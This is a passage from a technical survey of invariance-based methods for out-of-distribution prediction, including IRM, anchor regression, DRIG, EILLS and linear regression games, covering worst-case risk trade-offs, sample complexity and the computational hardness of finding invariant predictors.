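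On Colored MNIST, the method reached 60.0 percent accuracy, compared with 43.8 percent for IB-IRM, 20.4 percent for IRM and 9.9 percent for both ERM and IB-ERM. The method requires someone who can label the altered inputs, which may be difficult if those inputs no longer look like real examples.

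## When shifts are bounded

An invariant predictor loses the accuracy that unstable inputs could add. As shown earlier, this loss is worth accepting in linear regression if interventions can be arbitrarily large. But if interventions can only be small, the invariant predictor can have many times the error of pooled least squares.

### The threshold in k

Take the two-variable example again, and suppose that the test environment has s = 10 and

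X2 = kY + N2.

The training environments have k = 1, and the reversed meter has k = −1. The error of a linear rule is now

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − bk)·X1 + (1 − bk)·N_Y − b·N2,

so its risk is 10·[(1 − a − bk)² + (1 − bk)²] + b². For the pooled rule, with a = 1/16 and b = 15/16, this equals

10·[(15(1 − k)/16)² + (1 − 15k/16)²] + 225/256.

"Predict X1" has risk 10 whatever k is. Multiplying out the squares shows that the pooled rule has the lower risk when

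60k² − 124k + 33 < 0,

which holds for k between about 0.31 and 1.75. The effect of Y on X2 can therefore shrink by two thirds, or grow by three quarters, before ERM loses its advantage. The table also includes a compromise, 0.46·X1 + 0.77·X2.

| k | Pooled least squares | Compromise | Predict X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73.6 | 49.0 | 10 |
| 0 | 19.7 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 10 |
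| 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 13.5 | 10 |

The right choice of rule depends on the range of k. For a fixed rule, the risk is convex in k, so it is largest at one end of the range. If the range includes zero, "predict X1" has the smallest worst-case risk, because at k = 0 every linear rule has risk 10(1 − a)² + 10 + b², which is at least 10.

If k is always positive, some weight on X2 helps. With weights 1 − b and b, the risk differs from 10 by

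b²·[10(1 − k)² + 10k² + 1] − 20bk,

which is negative for any small enough positive b. For k between 0.5 and 1.5, the best weights are 6/13 and 10/13, which give the compromise in the table and a worst-case risk of 4.6.

An analyst who instead cares about average risk needs to know the probability of a bad shift. If the meter is reversed with probability ρ and otherwise works as in training, the pooled rule has the lower expected risk when ρ is below 1/8.

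The training data contain no information about the range of k, since k = 1 in both environments. Unlabelled inputs from the test environment would help, because the slope of X2 on X1 equals k. But this works only if X1 influences X2 solely through Y, which is again a causal assumption.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a method that protects against shifts up to a chosen size. It uses an anchor A, an observed variable that influences the other variables but is not influenced by them, such as the environment label. The method splits the residual Y − v·X of a linear rule into the part that a linear function of A can predict, written P_A(Y − v·X), and the remainder. It then minimizes

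E[(remainder)²] + γ·E[(P_A(Y − v·X))²].

Here γ ≥ 0 is a tuning parameter, unrelated to the coefficient vector γ of earlier sections. When A is the environment label, the predictable part is the mean residual in each environment. Three values of γ give familiar methods:

- At γ = 0, the method removes each environment's mean from the data before fitting.
- At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is pooled least squares.
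- As γ goes to infinity, the result tends to two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variable estimate.

An instrument is a variable that shifts the inputs, affects the target only through them, and is unrelated to hidden causes. If the anchor is an instrument and shifts the inputs in enough directions, the last limit is the causal rule. The method also works with anchors that affect the target or hidden variables directly, but the limit is then generally not the causal rule.

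To compute the estimate, one multiplies the parts of X and Y that A predicts by √γ, leaves the remainders unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares on the result.

**The theorem.** Let H stand for the hidden variables and collect X, Y and H in one vector. The model is

(X, Y, H) = B·(X, Y, H) + ε + MA,

where B contains the causal coefficients and M the effects of the anchor. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of A. A test environment replaces MA by a shift δ that is uncorrelated with ε. Write T = E[(MA)(MA)ᵀ] for the second moments of the training shifts. For every linear rule, the anchor objective equals the largest risk over all shifts with

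δδᵀ ⪯ γT.

This condition means that (p·δ)² ≤ γ·pᵀTp for every vector p. In each direction, the squared shift is at most γ times the mean squared shift in training.

The proof has four steps:

1. Solve the equations to get (X, Y, H) = (I − B)⁻¹(ε + δ). The residual is therefore p·(ε + δ) for some vector p that depends on v and B but not on the shift.
2. Since ε has mean zero and is uncorrelated with δ, the risk is E[(p·ε)²] + E[(p·δ)²].
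3. The second term is at most γ·pᵀTp. If pᵀTp > 0, the shift δ = √γ·Tp/√(pᵀTp) reaches this limit and satisfies the condition on δ. If pᵀTp = 0, the second term is always zero.
4. In training, the part of the residual that A predicts is p·MA, and the remainder is p·ε. The first term of the objective is therefore E[(p·ε)²], and the second is γ·pᵀTp.

The theorem gives an equality, not just an upper bound, so minimizing the objective yields the linear rule with the smallest worst-case risk over these shifts.

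An example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows the trade-off in the presence of a hidden common cause. Let A be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

X = A + H + N_X

Y = X + 2H + N_Y

where H and the noise terms have variance 1. Minimizing the objective gives the coefficient 1 + 2/(2 + γ). A test environment replaces A by a constant t, which leads to these risks:

| γ | Coefficient | Risk, t = 0 | Risk, t = 1.8 | Risk, t = 5 |
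|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Infinite (causal) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient isn't always the safe choice either. In another of their examples, where the shift acts on the hidden common cause, the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every shift size considered.

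If one anchor moves X1 by 1 and H by 2, the theorem covers only shifts that move H twice as far as X1. Adding anchors covers more directions, but protecting against shifts that never happen reduces accuracy.

In the two-variable example, the environment label is useless as an anchor because all variables have mean zero at both s = 10 and s = 20. The penalty is therefore zero for every rule, and anchor regression returns pooled least squares for every γ.

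The result changes if the two environments keep s = 10 but shift X2 by 1 and −1. The weight on X2 is then 10/(11 + γ) and the remaining weight is on X1, so as γ increases, the method moves from pooled least squares towards "predict X1". At γ = 1 the worst-case risk is 1.67, compared with 10 for the causal rule.

### Using changes in variance

DRIG, short for distributional robustness via invariant gradients, also learns from changes in variance. *Causality-oriented robustness* gives its objective as

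R_0(v) + γ·Σ ω_e·(R_e(v) − R_0(v)),

where the weights ω_e sum to 1. Environment 0 is a reference environment whose noise has the smallest second moments in every direction. At γ = 0 the method fits only this environment, and at γ = 1 it is pooled least squares. The objective is strictly convex for γ ≥ 1, so it has no bad local minima. If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG is identical to anchor regression.

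Let S_e be the second-moment matrix of all the noise terms in environment e, including hidden influences. The residual is again p times the noise, so R_e(v) = pᵀS_e p. The objective therefore equals pᵀQp, with

Q = S_0 + γ·Σ ω_e·(S_e − S_0).

DRIG minimizes an objective equal to the worst-case risk over all test environments whose noise has second moments of at most Q.

In one example, the second environment adds a random shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to a single input. With γ = 5, DRIG covers additional shifts with a mean square of up to 3.125, while anchor regression covers them only up to 1.125 because it amplifies only the shift's mean.

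In the two-variable example, DRIG with equal weights is least squares for an environment with s = 10 + 5γ. As γ grows, it moves towards using X2 as the prediction, the opposite of what IRM selects. DRIG protects against more noise in X1 and Y because the training environments differ in that noise, and X2 is the better predictor under such shifts. This doesn't contradict DRIG's causal limit, which requires that the perturbations don't act on the target.

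DRIG's class can include a change in k, because kY + N2 equals Y plus a noise term that correlates with Y. But for this, the noise in X2 must vary across the training environments. Suppose that in the second environment s = 20 and N2 has variance 5. At γ = 42, the class then includes the reversed meter at s = 10. The resulting rule still gives X2 a weight of 0.72 and has a risk of 51 in that environment. The rule is optimal for the class as a whole, which also contains environments where Y has noise variance 220 and "predict X1" has risk 220.

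*Causality-oriented robustness* tests DRIG on measurements of ten genes, with 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten training environments that each perturb one gene. The test environments perturb other genes. DRIG's worst-case error fell as γ increased, levelled off above about 5, and was generally lower than anchor regression's. The comparison covers only the 50 test environments where least squares on undisturbed cells did worst, which favours methods that differ from least squares.

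A second test involved predicting heart rates in intensive care, using 784 training observations from four US regions and 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG improved on pooled least squares, while anchor regression did not. No training region satisfied the condition on the reference environment, so the theorem does not explain this gain.

### Keeping some unstable features

Partial invariance drops the inputs whose relation to the target may change drastically and keeps those whose relation changes only moderately. Suppose the two-variable example has a third input, X3 = mY + N3, where N3 is independent noise of variance 1. Suppose also that k lies between 0.5 and 1.5, m between −1 and 1, and s = 10.

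At m = 0, putting a weight c on X3 adds c² to the risk. The average of the risks at m = 1 and m = −1 is at least as high as the risk at m = 0, so putting weight on X3 raises the worst-case risk. The best rule drops X3 and keeps the earlier compromise between X1 and X2, with a worst-case risk of 4.6. A fully invariant rule would also drop X2 and have a risk of 10.

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) classifies shifts by the causal effects they change. A change in k is an edge-strength shift, meaning that one variable's direct effect on another changes. The paper shows that stable predictors protect against the worst case but can do worse on average than unstable ones, so the choice depends on how likely large shifts are.

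The main example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to admit would remove the reason for the low risk. If the data had recorded admission to intensive care, a predictor could have kept asthma as an input and adjusted for admission. An analyst who knows the causal graph can sometimes remove a single unstable effect and keep the other information in the same input.

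Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, give a condition for dropping a whole component of a predictor. Suppose that the best rule is f + g in training and f + g′ at test time, with the same distribution of inputs. Compared with f alone, using f + g changes the test risk by

E[g²] − 2E[g·g′].

Dropping g therefore helps if E[g·g′]/E[g²] is below 1/2. If g′ is a scaled-down version of g, dropping g helps when it loses more than half its strength. Lin and colleagues apply this condition to nonlinear components, but the algebra is the same for linear ones.

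The lower threshold in the running example is 0.31 rather than about 0.5 because reducing k also changes the distribution of X2, which their result assumes is fixed.

### Hidden causes that change the regression

The relation between X and Y can also change when every structural equation stays the same but the distribution of a hidden common cause shifts. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, study this problem with labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the test environment. A small case of their model is

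X1 = Z + W1

X2 = H + W2

Y = X1 + H + U

where all the variables on the right other than X1 are unobserved and independent, with variance 1 in training. At test time H has variance h. The best coefficient on X1 is always 1, but the best coefficient on X2 is h/(h + 1), which equals 0.5 in training and 0.8 at h = 4.

The method learns a few linear combinations of the inputs and a regression on them. It minimizes the training risk plus a small ridge penalty and η/2 times the squared difference between the training and test second moments of those combinations. A large η favours combinations whose second moments stay the same, which here means keeping only X1.

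Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove that, with enough regularization, nearly all local optima avoid the directions through which H enters the inputs. The gap between test and training risk then approaches the smallest possible for rules that avoid those directions.

But a small gap relative to that benchmark does not imply a low test risk. In the small case, least squares from the training environment has test risk 1.25 + 0.25h, while the invariant rule, which uses X1 alone, has risk 1 + h. Least squares is therefore better whenever h exceeds 1/3. At h = 4, it has both a lower risk (2.25 compared with 5) and a smaller gap (0.75 compared with 3). As with k, invariance lowers test risk only if the relation weakens enough.

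### How the guarantees compare with IRM's

The guarantees for IRM, anchor regression and DRIG cover different classes of shifts:

| Method | Shifts covered | Assumed size limit | Trade-off parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, in the linear theorem | Any change that keeps the linear relation between Y and its causes and leaves the noise in Y uncorrelated with them | None | λ in IRMv1, not linked to shift size |
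| Anchor regression | Shifts in directions seen in the training means | γ times the mean squared training shift | γ |
| DRIG | Changes in the second moments of the noise | Reference moments plus γ times their average increase in training | γ and the weights ω_e |

IRM requires no estimate of the size or direction of future shifts, but it needs a relation that stays the same and training environments diverse enough to identify it. Anchor regression and DRIG don't need to identify the causal rule, and their guarantees hold with few environments and with hidden common causes, as long as future shifts resemble those in training and stay below the assumed limit.

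If the inputs shift more than assumed, the causal rule's risk doesn't change, but the risk of a fixed anchor rule grows with the square of the shift. In the hidden-cause example with γ = 5, the guarantee covers |t| up to 2.24, but the anchor rule still has lower risk than the causal rule until |t| reaches 3.46. A shift in a direction that never occurred in training can cause large errors however large γ is.

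If the variables, including a continuous anchor, are jointly Gaussian, setting the trade-off parameter γ to 3.84 minimizes the 95th percentile of the risk across values of the anchor. For other data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend cross-validation that keeps each environment entirely in either the training part or the validation part. The analyst picks a percentile of the per-environment error and chooses the γ that minimizes it.

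In a test on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals, with the day as the anchor, anchor regression reduced the 90th percentile of prediction error by 10 percent compared with least squares. The best γ for that percentile was about 2. The procedure assumes that future differences between environments resemble past ones, so it could not prepare an analyst for a change in k that never occurred in training.

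*Causality-oriented robustness* recommends choosing γ from domain knowledge when no test data are available. With unlabelled test inputs, a version called DRIG-A sets γ and the weights so that the combined training moments match those of the test inputs. In the original two-variable example with the meter reversed, no choice of γ and weights can achieve this match, because X1 and X2 covary positively in both training environments and negatively at test time, but the analyst could at least take the poor match as a warning.

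IRMv1 can also compromise between accuracy and invariance. At λ = 10, the earlier weights of 0.36 and 0.77 give a worst-case risk of about 5.0 for k between 0.5 and 1.5, close to the minimum of 4.6. But the linear theorem provides no way to choose λ for a given range of k, and validation on the training environments would select λ = 0.

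## Finite samples and computation

The linear guarantee and most of the examples so far use exact expectations. An analyst has only averages over finitely many data points, and these are never exactly equal in any two environments. Finding an invariant rule can also take too long to be practical, even when the expectations are known.

### Exact invariance disappears in a sample

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes IRM as extremely fragile to sampling, because a predictor that is invariant in the population may not be invariant in the data. The two-variable example shows how large this effect can be. With exact expectations, invariance at s = 10 and s = 20 requires 10Q + b² = 0 and 20Q + b² = 0, where b is the weight on X2 and Q is the expression in both weights from the earlier solution. Only the zero rule and "predict X1" satisfy both equations.

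Now suppose that each environment supplies n data points. Let h₁₀ and h₂₀ be the sample averages of X1·N_Y in the two environments. Their expected values are zero, but their standard deviations are 10/√n and 20/√n. Close to "predict X1", the sampled conditions are approximately

10Q + b² = h₁₀ and 20Q + b² = h₂₀.

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives

b² = 2h₁₀ − h₂₀.

The right-hand side is as likely to be negative as positive, so in about half of all samples no rule near "predict X1" satisfies both conditions, however large n is. The only solutions left are the zero rule and one other rule close to zero, so IRM with an exact constraint predicts almost nothing.

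In the other half of the samples, the solution splits into two, one with a small positive weight on X2 and one with a small negative weight. The positive one is the IRM solution because it has lower training risk. Its weight on X2 is typically about 0.17 with a million points per environment, and it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

Adding a third environment, such as s = 15, makes the exact constraint worse, because three ellipses estimated from samples almost never meet anywhere except at zero, so IRM returns the zero rule. The same happens with d inputs once there are more than d environments. By the earlier dimension count, that many environments generally single out the causal rule when the expectations are exact.

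### How fast λ can grow

The penalty in IRMv1 allows small violations of the invariance constraint, but the appropriate λ depends on the sample size. If λ stays fixed, X2 keeps a weight of roughly (18.75/λ)^(1/3) even with unlimited data. This weight approaches zero only if λ increases with n.

λ must not increase too fast with n, though. When no exact solution exists near "predict X1", the smallest penalty there is about 0.8(2h₁₀ − h₂₀)², which averages 640/n. The zero rule has no penalty, and its summed risk is 60, compared with 30 for "predict X1". The zero rule therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective when 640λ/n exceeds about 30, which means λ exceeds about 0.047n. With a million points per environment, this threshold is about 47,000.

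λ should grow with the sample size n, but more slowly than n. The constants depend on the noise and on how different the environments are, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

### Sample complexity of an approximate constraint

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* gives what it describes as the first finite-sample analysis of IRM. It replaces the exact constraint with a limit ε on the IRMv1 penalty:

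minimize the average training risk,

subject to an average squared gradient of at most ε.

The gradient is with respect to a scalar multiplier of the prediction, as in IRMv1. The empirical version replaces both averages with estimates from the data.

The main theorem considers a finite set of |H| candidate predictors. It assumes that the loss never exceeds L and that the gradient from a single data point never exceeds L′. Let κ be the smallest distance between any candidate's penalty and the limit ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every solution of the empirical problem satisfies the true constraint and has a risk within ν of the best allowed, provided that the total number of data points exceeds

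max(16L′⁴/κ², 8L²/ν²)·log(4|H|/δ).

The proof has two parts. First, the sample must be large enough to put every candidate on the correct side of the limit, which is why κ matters. The usual argument for ERM then bounds the error in the risk. For ERM alone, the corresponding requirement is

(8L²/ν²)·log(2|H|/δ).

Suppose targets and predictions lie between −1 and 1, so L and L′ are both 4. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and ν = κ = 0.1, the formulas give about 136,000 data points for ERM and 4.6 million for IRM. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, so they don't show that IRM needs 34 times as much data. For linear rules with continuous coefficients, κ would usually be zero, because some candidate has a penalty of exactly ε. The paper extends its results to infinite classes separately.

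**When only the input distribution shifts.** If the mean of Y given all the inputs is the same everywhere, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor. The requirement for IRM is then the larger of

(8L²/ν²)·log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2/δ).

The second term doesn't contain |H| because only the best predictor has to pass the sampled constraint. The paper concludes that neither method is clearly better in this case. IRM can't have a lower limiting error than ERM here, and its bound is never smaller.

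**When inputs include effects of Y or share hidden causes with it.** For the linear and polynomial models in the paper, ERM remains biased with unlimited data. IRM gets within a distance of order √ε of the desired predictor with

(16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2|H|/δ)

data points. Halving the distance requires an ε four times smaller and therefore 16 times as much data, the same rate as in the sampled two-variable example. The number of environments must be of the order d^p for d inputs and a polynomial of degree p, so it grows linearly with d in linear regression.

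The paper's proof that the desired predictor minimizes OOD risk assumes that the noise in Y has the same variance in every environment. The proof therefore doesn't cover the two-variable example, where the variance changes with s.

Experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST agree with the theory. In one version, selective sampling links colour to digit without changing how the label depends on the image, and IRM and ERM perform similarly. In the other three, colour depends on the label, a hidden common cause, or both. IRM does much better than ERM out of distribution on these versions, and ERM does poorly regardless of the amount of data.

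### Environment invariant linear least squares

A different penalty gives much faster error rates and can need only two environments. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, consider a regression

Y = β*·X + noise,

where β* is non-zero only for an unknown set of important inputs. The noise has mean zero given those inputs in every environment, but it may correlate with the others. Its distribution may change between environments, unlike in Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP), which requires the same residual distribution everywhere.

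Their method, EILLS, chooses the coefficients β that minimize

average of R_e(β) + γ·Σ_j 1{β_j ≠ 0}·(average of E[X_j(Y − β·X)]²).

Both averages run over the training environments, and γ is a tuning parameter. The indicator 1{β_j ≠ 0} is 1 if the rule uses input j and 0 otherwise. The penalty is therefore zero if the residual is uncorrelated with every selected input in every environment, which means the best coefficients on those inputs are the same across environments.

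The indicator is essential because, without it, the residual would also have to be uncorrelated with X2 when the rule uses only X1, and the method would penalize "predict X1". The risk term stops the method from selecting no variables.

IRM's linear test uses the same correlations but combines them into one sum for each environment:

Σ_j β_j·E[X_j(Y − β·X)] = 0.

Positive and negative terms can cancel in this sum, which is how the rule 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 passes the linear test in the two-bit problem. EILLS squares each correlation separately, so if γ is large enough, it rejects that rule and selects 0.8·X1.

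In the two-variable example with s = 10 and s = 20, EILLS compares four subsets of the variables. The table gives each subset's average risk and its penalty before multiplying by γ, both computed at the coefficients that minimize the penalty on that subset. At these values of γ, those coefficients are almost identical to the ones that minimize the whole objective.

| Inputs selected | Average risk | Penalty | Objective, γ = 100 | Objective, γ = 200 |
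|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| X1 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| X2 | 0.97 | 0.094 | 10.4 | 19.8 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.94 | 0.089 | 9.8 | 18.7 |

At γ = 100, EILLS still uses both inputs. Once γ passes about 158, it selects only X1, with a coefficient of exactly 1. IRMv1 gives X2 some weight at every finite λ, because a small weight incurs only a tiny penalty. In EILLS, selecting X2 adds a fixed penalty, because no coefficients on X2 alone or on both inputs are optimal in both environments.

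More similar environments need a larger γ. With s = 10 and s = 11, the threshold rises from 158 to about 5,080.

An input is spurious if its correlation with the noise, averaged over the training environments, is not zero. Fan and colleagues prove that β* is the only minimizer for large enough γ if, for every set of inputs containing a spurious one, the best linear coefficients on that set differ between at least two environments. Their threshold for γ depends on the ratio between the squared average bias that spurious inputs introduce and how much this bias varies between environments.

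They illustrate the condition with a version of the running example in which the variances of X1 and N_Y are both 0.5 and

X2 = kY + N2,

where k differs between the two environments. The condition holds unless the two values of k are equal or multiply to 1. The second exception is a coincidence. With k = 2 and k = 0.5, the slope of Y on X2 is 0.4 in both environments, so X2 looks as invariant as X1 in a comparison of slopes. The two rules even have the same average training risk of 0.5, so the objective can't separate them. If the two values of k are opposite, such as 1 and −1, the biases cancel out, and pooled least squares already finds the right rule.

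The condition is close to the weakest possible for a method that uses only linear information. If all the variables are Gaussian and the condition fails, the mean of Y given some other set of inputs is also the same linear function in every environment, so a method that compares only these means can't identify the important set. Other information, such as the residual variance, may still help. In the example with k = 2 and k = 0.5, the residual variance given X2 is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, while given X1 it is 0.5 in both. With enough data, ICP would therefore reject X2.

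Two environments can be enough for EILLS, however many spurious inputs there are. In the earlier regression with two effects of Y, whose strengths were (2, 1) and (1, 2), IRM combined the effects into one feature that looked stable. EILLS assesses each input separately. For every set of inputs that includes an effect, the best coefficients change between the two environments, so EILLS selects only X1.

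This advantage depends on observing the important inputs directly. If a rotation mixes causes and effects, the causal rule generally uses every input, and each may correlate with the noise, in which case EILLS would reject the rule. The linear theorem for IRM allows such mixing but typically requires many more environments.

**Error rates.** Suppose there are m environments with n data points each. If the inputs are not too strongly correlated, the important coefficients are not too small, and a constant γ is large enough, the distance between the estimate and β* is at most of the order

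√(d/(nm)) + d/n.

When n is much larger than dm, the first term dominates. Its rate is the best possible for linear regression on nm data points, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The full bound also contains a factor γ, which makes the bound larger when the environments differ only slightly.

With enough data, EILLS selects all the important inputs and no spurious ones with high probability. It may also keep harmless inputs unrelated to the noise. Adding a fixed penalty for each selected input removes these and leaves exactly the important ones with high probability, even when there are more inputs than data points per environment. Excluding a weakly spurious input takes a lot of data, but the overall error can be small before then.

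Fan and colleagues also relate the coefficient error to OOD risk, which Theorem 9 for IRM doesn't do. They consider all environments that keep the mean of Y given the important inputs, with a noise variance and second moments of the inputs of at most σ². The causal rule has OOD risk σ² over this class. For any other coefficients β, the excess OOD risk is between

σ²|β − β*|² and σ²d²|β − β*|² + 2σ²d·|β_out|,

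where β_out contains the coefficients on unimportant inputs. A small coefficient error therefore guarantees a small excess risk, provided that future inputs stay within the limit on their second moments.

Sampling error also restricts γ. In the two-variable example, the best rule on X1 alone has an average sampled penalty of about 80/n. At γ = 200 and n = 1,000, this adds 16 to the objective, which is enough to change which rule is selected in many samples. At n = 100,000, it adds 0.16. Unlike λ in IRMv1, γ can stay fixed as n increases.

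In their main simulation, Fan and colleagues use 12 inputs, three of them causes of Y, and two environments that differ in the equations for two of the inputs. The squared coefficient error of pooled least squares stays near 4 as n grows, while the error of EILLS is about 0.1 at n = 200. In one sample with n = 300, EILLS selects the three causes plus one harmless input for every penalty weight γ between 15 and 3,000. When γ is above about 4,000, the penalty outweighs the risk and EILLS drops two of the causes.

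The comparison favors the other invariance methods by tuning them with knowledge of the true coefficients. Even so, IRM and anchor regression both stay close to pooled least squares, and ICP often fails to select the causes at n = 1,000. The comparison uses a single simulated model, chosen in the paper that introduced EILLS, so it doesn't establish how the methods rank on other data.

### Why the search is hard

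Fan and colleagues find the exact minimum with an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as ICP's does. For larger problems, they use an approximation that Gu and co-authors introduced in 2024, and they report simulations with 70 inputs. The approximation replaces each yes-or-no choice of an input with a smooth random variable, which makes gradient descent possible but does not guarantee finding the minimum.

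It is NP-hard to decide whether, given two environments, there is a non-empty set of inputs whose best linear coefficients are all non-zero and are the same in both, even for Gaussian data with known second moments. So no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

One can prove this from the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete. Given a list of three-element sets, the problem is to decide whether some of them together contain every element exactly once. The corresponding regression problem has one input for each element, one for each set, and one extra input R.

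In the first environment, all inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each has covariance 1 with Y. The best coefficients on any subset are therefore all 1. In the second environment, the variances are still 1, but some inputs have small covariances:

- An element and a set that contains it have covariance t, for some small t > 0.
- R and each element have covariance t/2.
- The covariances with Y are 1 + 3t for sets, 1 + 3t/2 for elements, and 1 + Nt/2 for R, where N is the number of elements.

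Coefficients of 1 remain optimal in the second environment only if each selected input's covariances with the other selected inputs add up to the extra term in its covariance with Y. Therefore, if the subset includes a set, it must include all three of that set's elements; if it includes an element, it must include R and exactly one set that contains the element; and if it includes R, it must include every element.

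Selecting any input therefore leads to a selection of sets that covers every element exactly once. Conversely, any exact cover gives an invariant subset. A fast algorithm for finding invariant subsets would thus solve the exact cover problem. (Giving Y a large enough variance makes both environments valid Gaussian distributions.)

The difficulty remains under IRM's linear constraint when there are many environments. If d uncorrelated inputs each have variance 1 and covariance 1 with Y, an invariant rule v must satisfy Σv_i² = Σv_i. Adding an environment for each input that doubles that input's variance and its covariance with Y forces v_i² = v_i, so every coefficient must be 0 or 1.

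Finally, add an environment with the original variances in which input i has covariance 1 + a_i with Y, where a_i is an integer. This requires

Σ a_i·v_i = 0.

A non-zero invariant rule exists only if some of the integers a_i add up to zero. Deciding whether some do is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. So with d + 2 environments, even deciding whether exact IRM returns a non-zero rule is NP-hard.

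These worst-case results use specially constructed data, so they don't imply that a typical dataset is hard, and extra assumptions can make the problem easy. Fan and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could be both fast and statistically efficient whenever their identification condition holds. The constructions above don't answer that question, because they concern whether any invariant rule exists.

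### Linear regression games

Accepting a weaker guarantee can make the computation easier. *Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) gives each training environment its own coefficient vector and predicts with the sum of these vectors. Each environment is a player in a game and adjusts its vector to minimize its own risk, taking the other vectors as given. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its risk by changing only its own vector.

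With two environments and no limits on the coefficients, an equilibrium exists only if both environments have the same least-squares solution. Otherwise, each player can always change the sum of the two players' coefficients to its own environment's solution, and the other will change it back. Ahuja and colleagues therefore limit the size of every coefficient. The players then choose from bounded convex sets and have convex risks, so a standard theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

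A small example shows what the limits do. Let

Y = X1 + cH + N_Y

X2 = H + N2,

where H is hidden, all the variables on the right other than X1 have variance 1, and X1 is independent of the rest. Least squares gives X1 a weight of 1 and X2 a weight of c/2. Suppose that c is 1 in the first environment and 1.6 in the second, so the preferred weights on X2 are 0.5 and 0.8. Each player's coefficients must lie between −2 and 2.

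The players start at zero and take turns. The first sets its coefficient on X2 to 0.5, and the second adds 0.3 to bring the sum to 0.8. The first then lowers its coefficient to 0.2, and the second raises its own to 0.6. In the seventh round, the second player reaches its limit of 2. The first then settles at −1.5, and the sum stays at 0.5.

The equilibrium keeps the smaller of the two preferred weights, whereas pooled least squares gives 0.65. If the preferred weights had opposite signs, both players would reach their limits and the sum would be zero. Both players have the same preferred weight for X1, so it stays at 1.

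For linear models with hidden common causes, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria are closer to the ideal OOD predictor than ERM is, and they give algorithms that provably converge to these equilibria. IRMv1 has no such convergence guarantee because its penalty isn't convex, even for linear rules. But the equilibrium isn't necessarily invariant, and it can still be far from the ideal predictor.

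The improvement can be small, as in the two-variable example where X2 is an effect of Y. If the limits are wide enough, the equilibrium is the least-squares solution for s = 10, which gives X2 a weight of 10/11. Its risk with the meter reversed is 70.3, compared with 73.6 for pooled least squares and 10 for "predict X1".

### Small tests for invariance methods

Xiao and Madhyastha argue that linear tests for invariance methods, such as the six problems of Aubin and co-authors, should also vary the size of the true coefficients.

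Xiao and Madhyastha's experiment uses a regression based on the 2019 synthetic experiment, with or without hidden common causes and with two noise patterns. The original set-up fixed the best coefficients at 1, but they draw the weights from X1 to Y and from Y to X2 from a Gaussian distribution with a scale of either 0.35 or 0.1. IRMv1 does better than ERM in all four settings when the scale is 0.35 and worse in all four when it is 0.1.

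They suggest that IRMv1 has difficulty when the true coefficients are far from the fixed value of 1 in its final regression. The representation can absorb any change of scale, so the exact objective can't fully explain this difficulty, but scale could still affect gradient descent or the choice of λ.

Reducing the weights also makes the test easier for ERM, which then relies less on X2 and has a smaller error. In a one-dimensional version with unit noise in Y and X2, ERM's coefficient on X2 falls from about 0.31 to 0.10 when the effect of Y on X2 falls from 0.35 to 0.1. A test could separate the two explanations by varying the weights from X1 to Y while holding the effect on X2 fixed, and adjusting λ to the units of the target.
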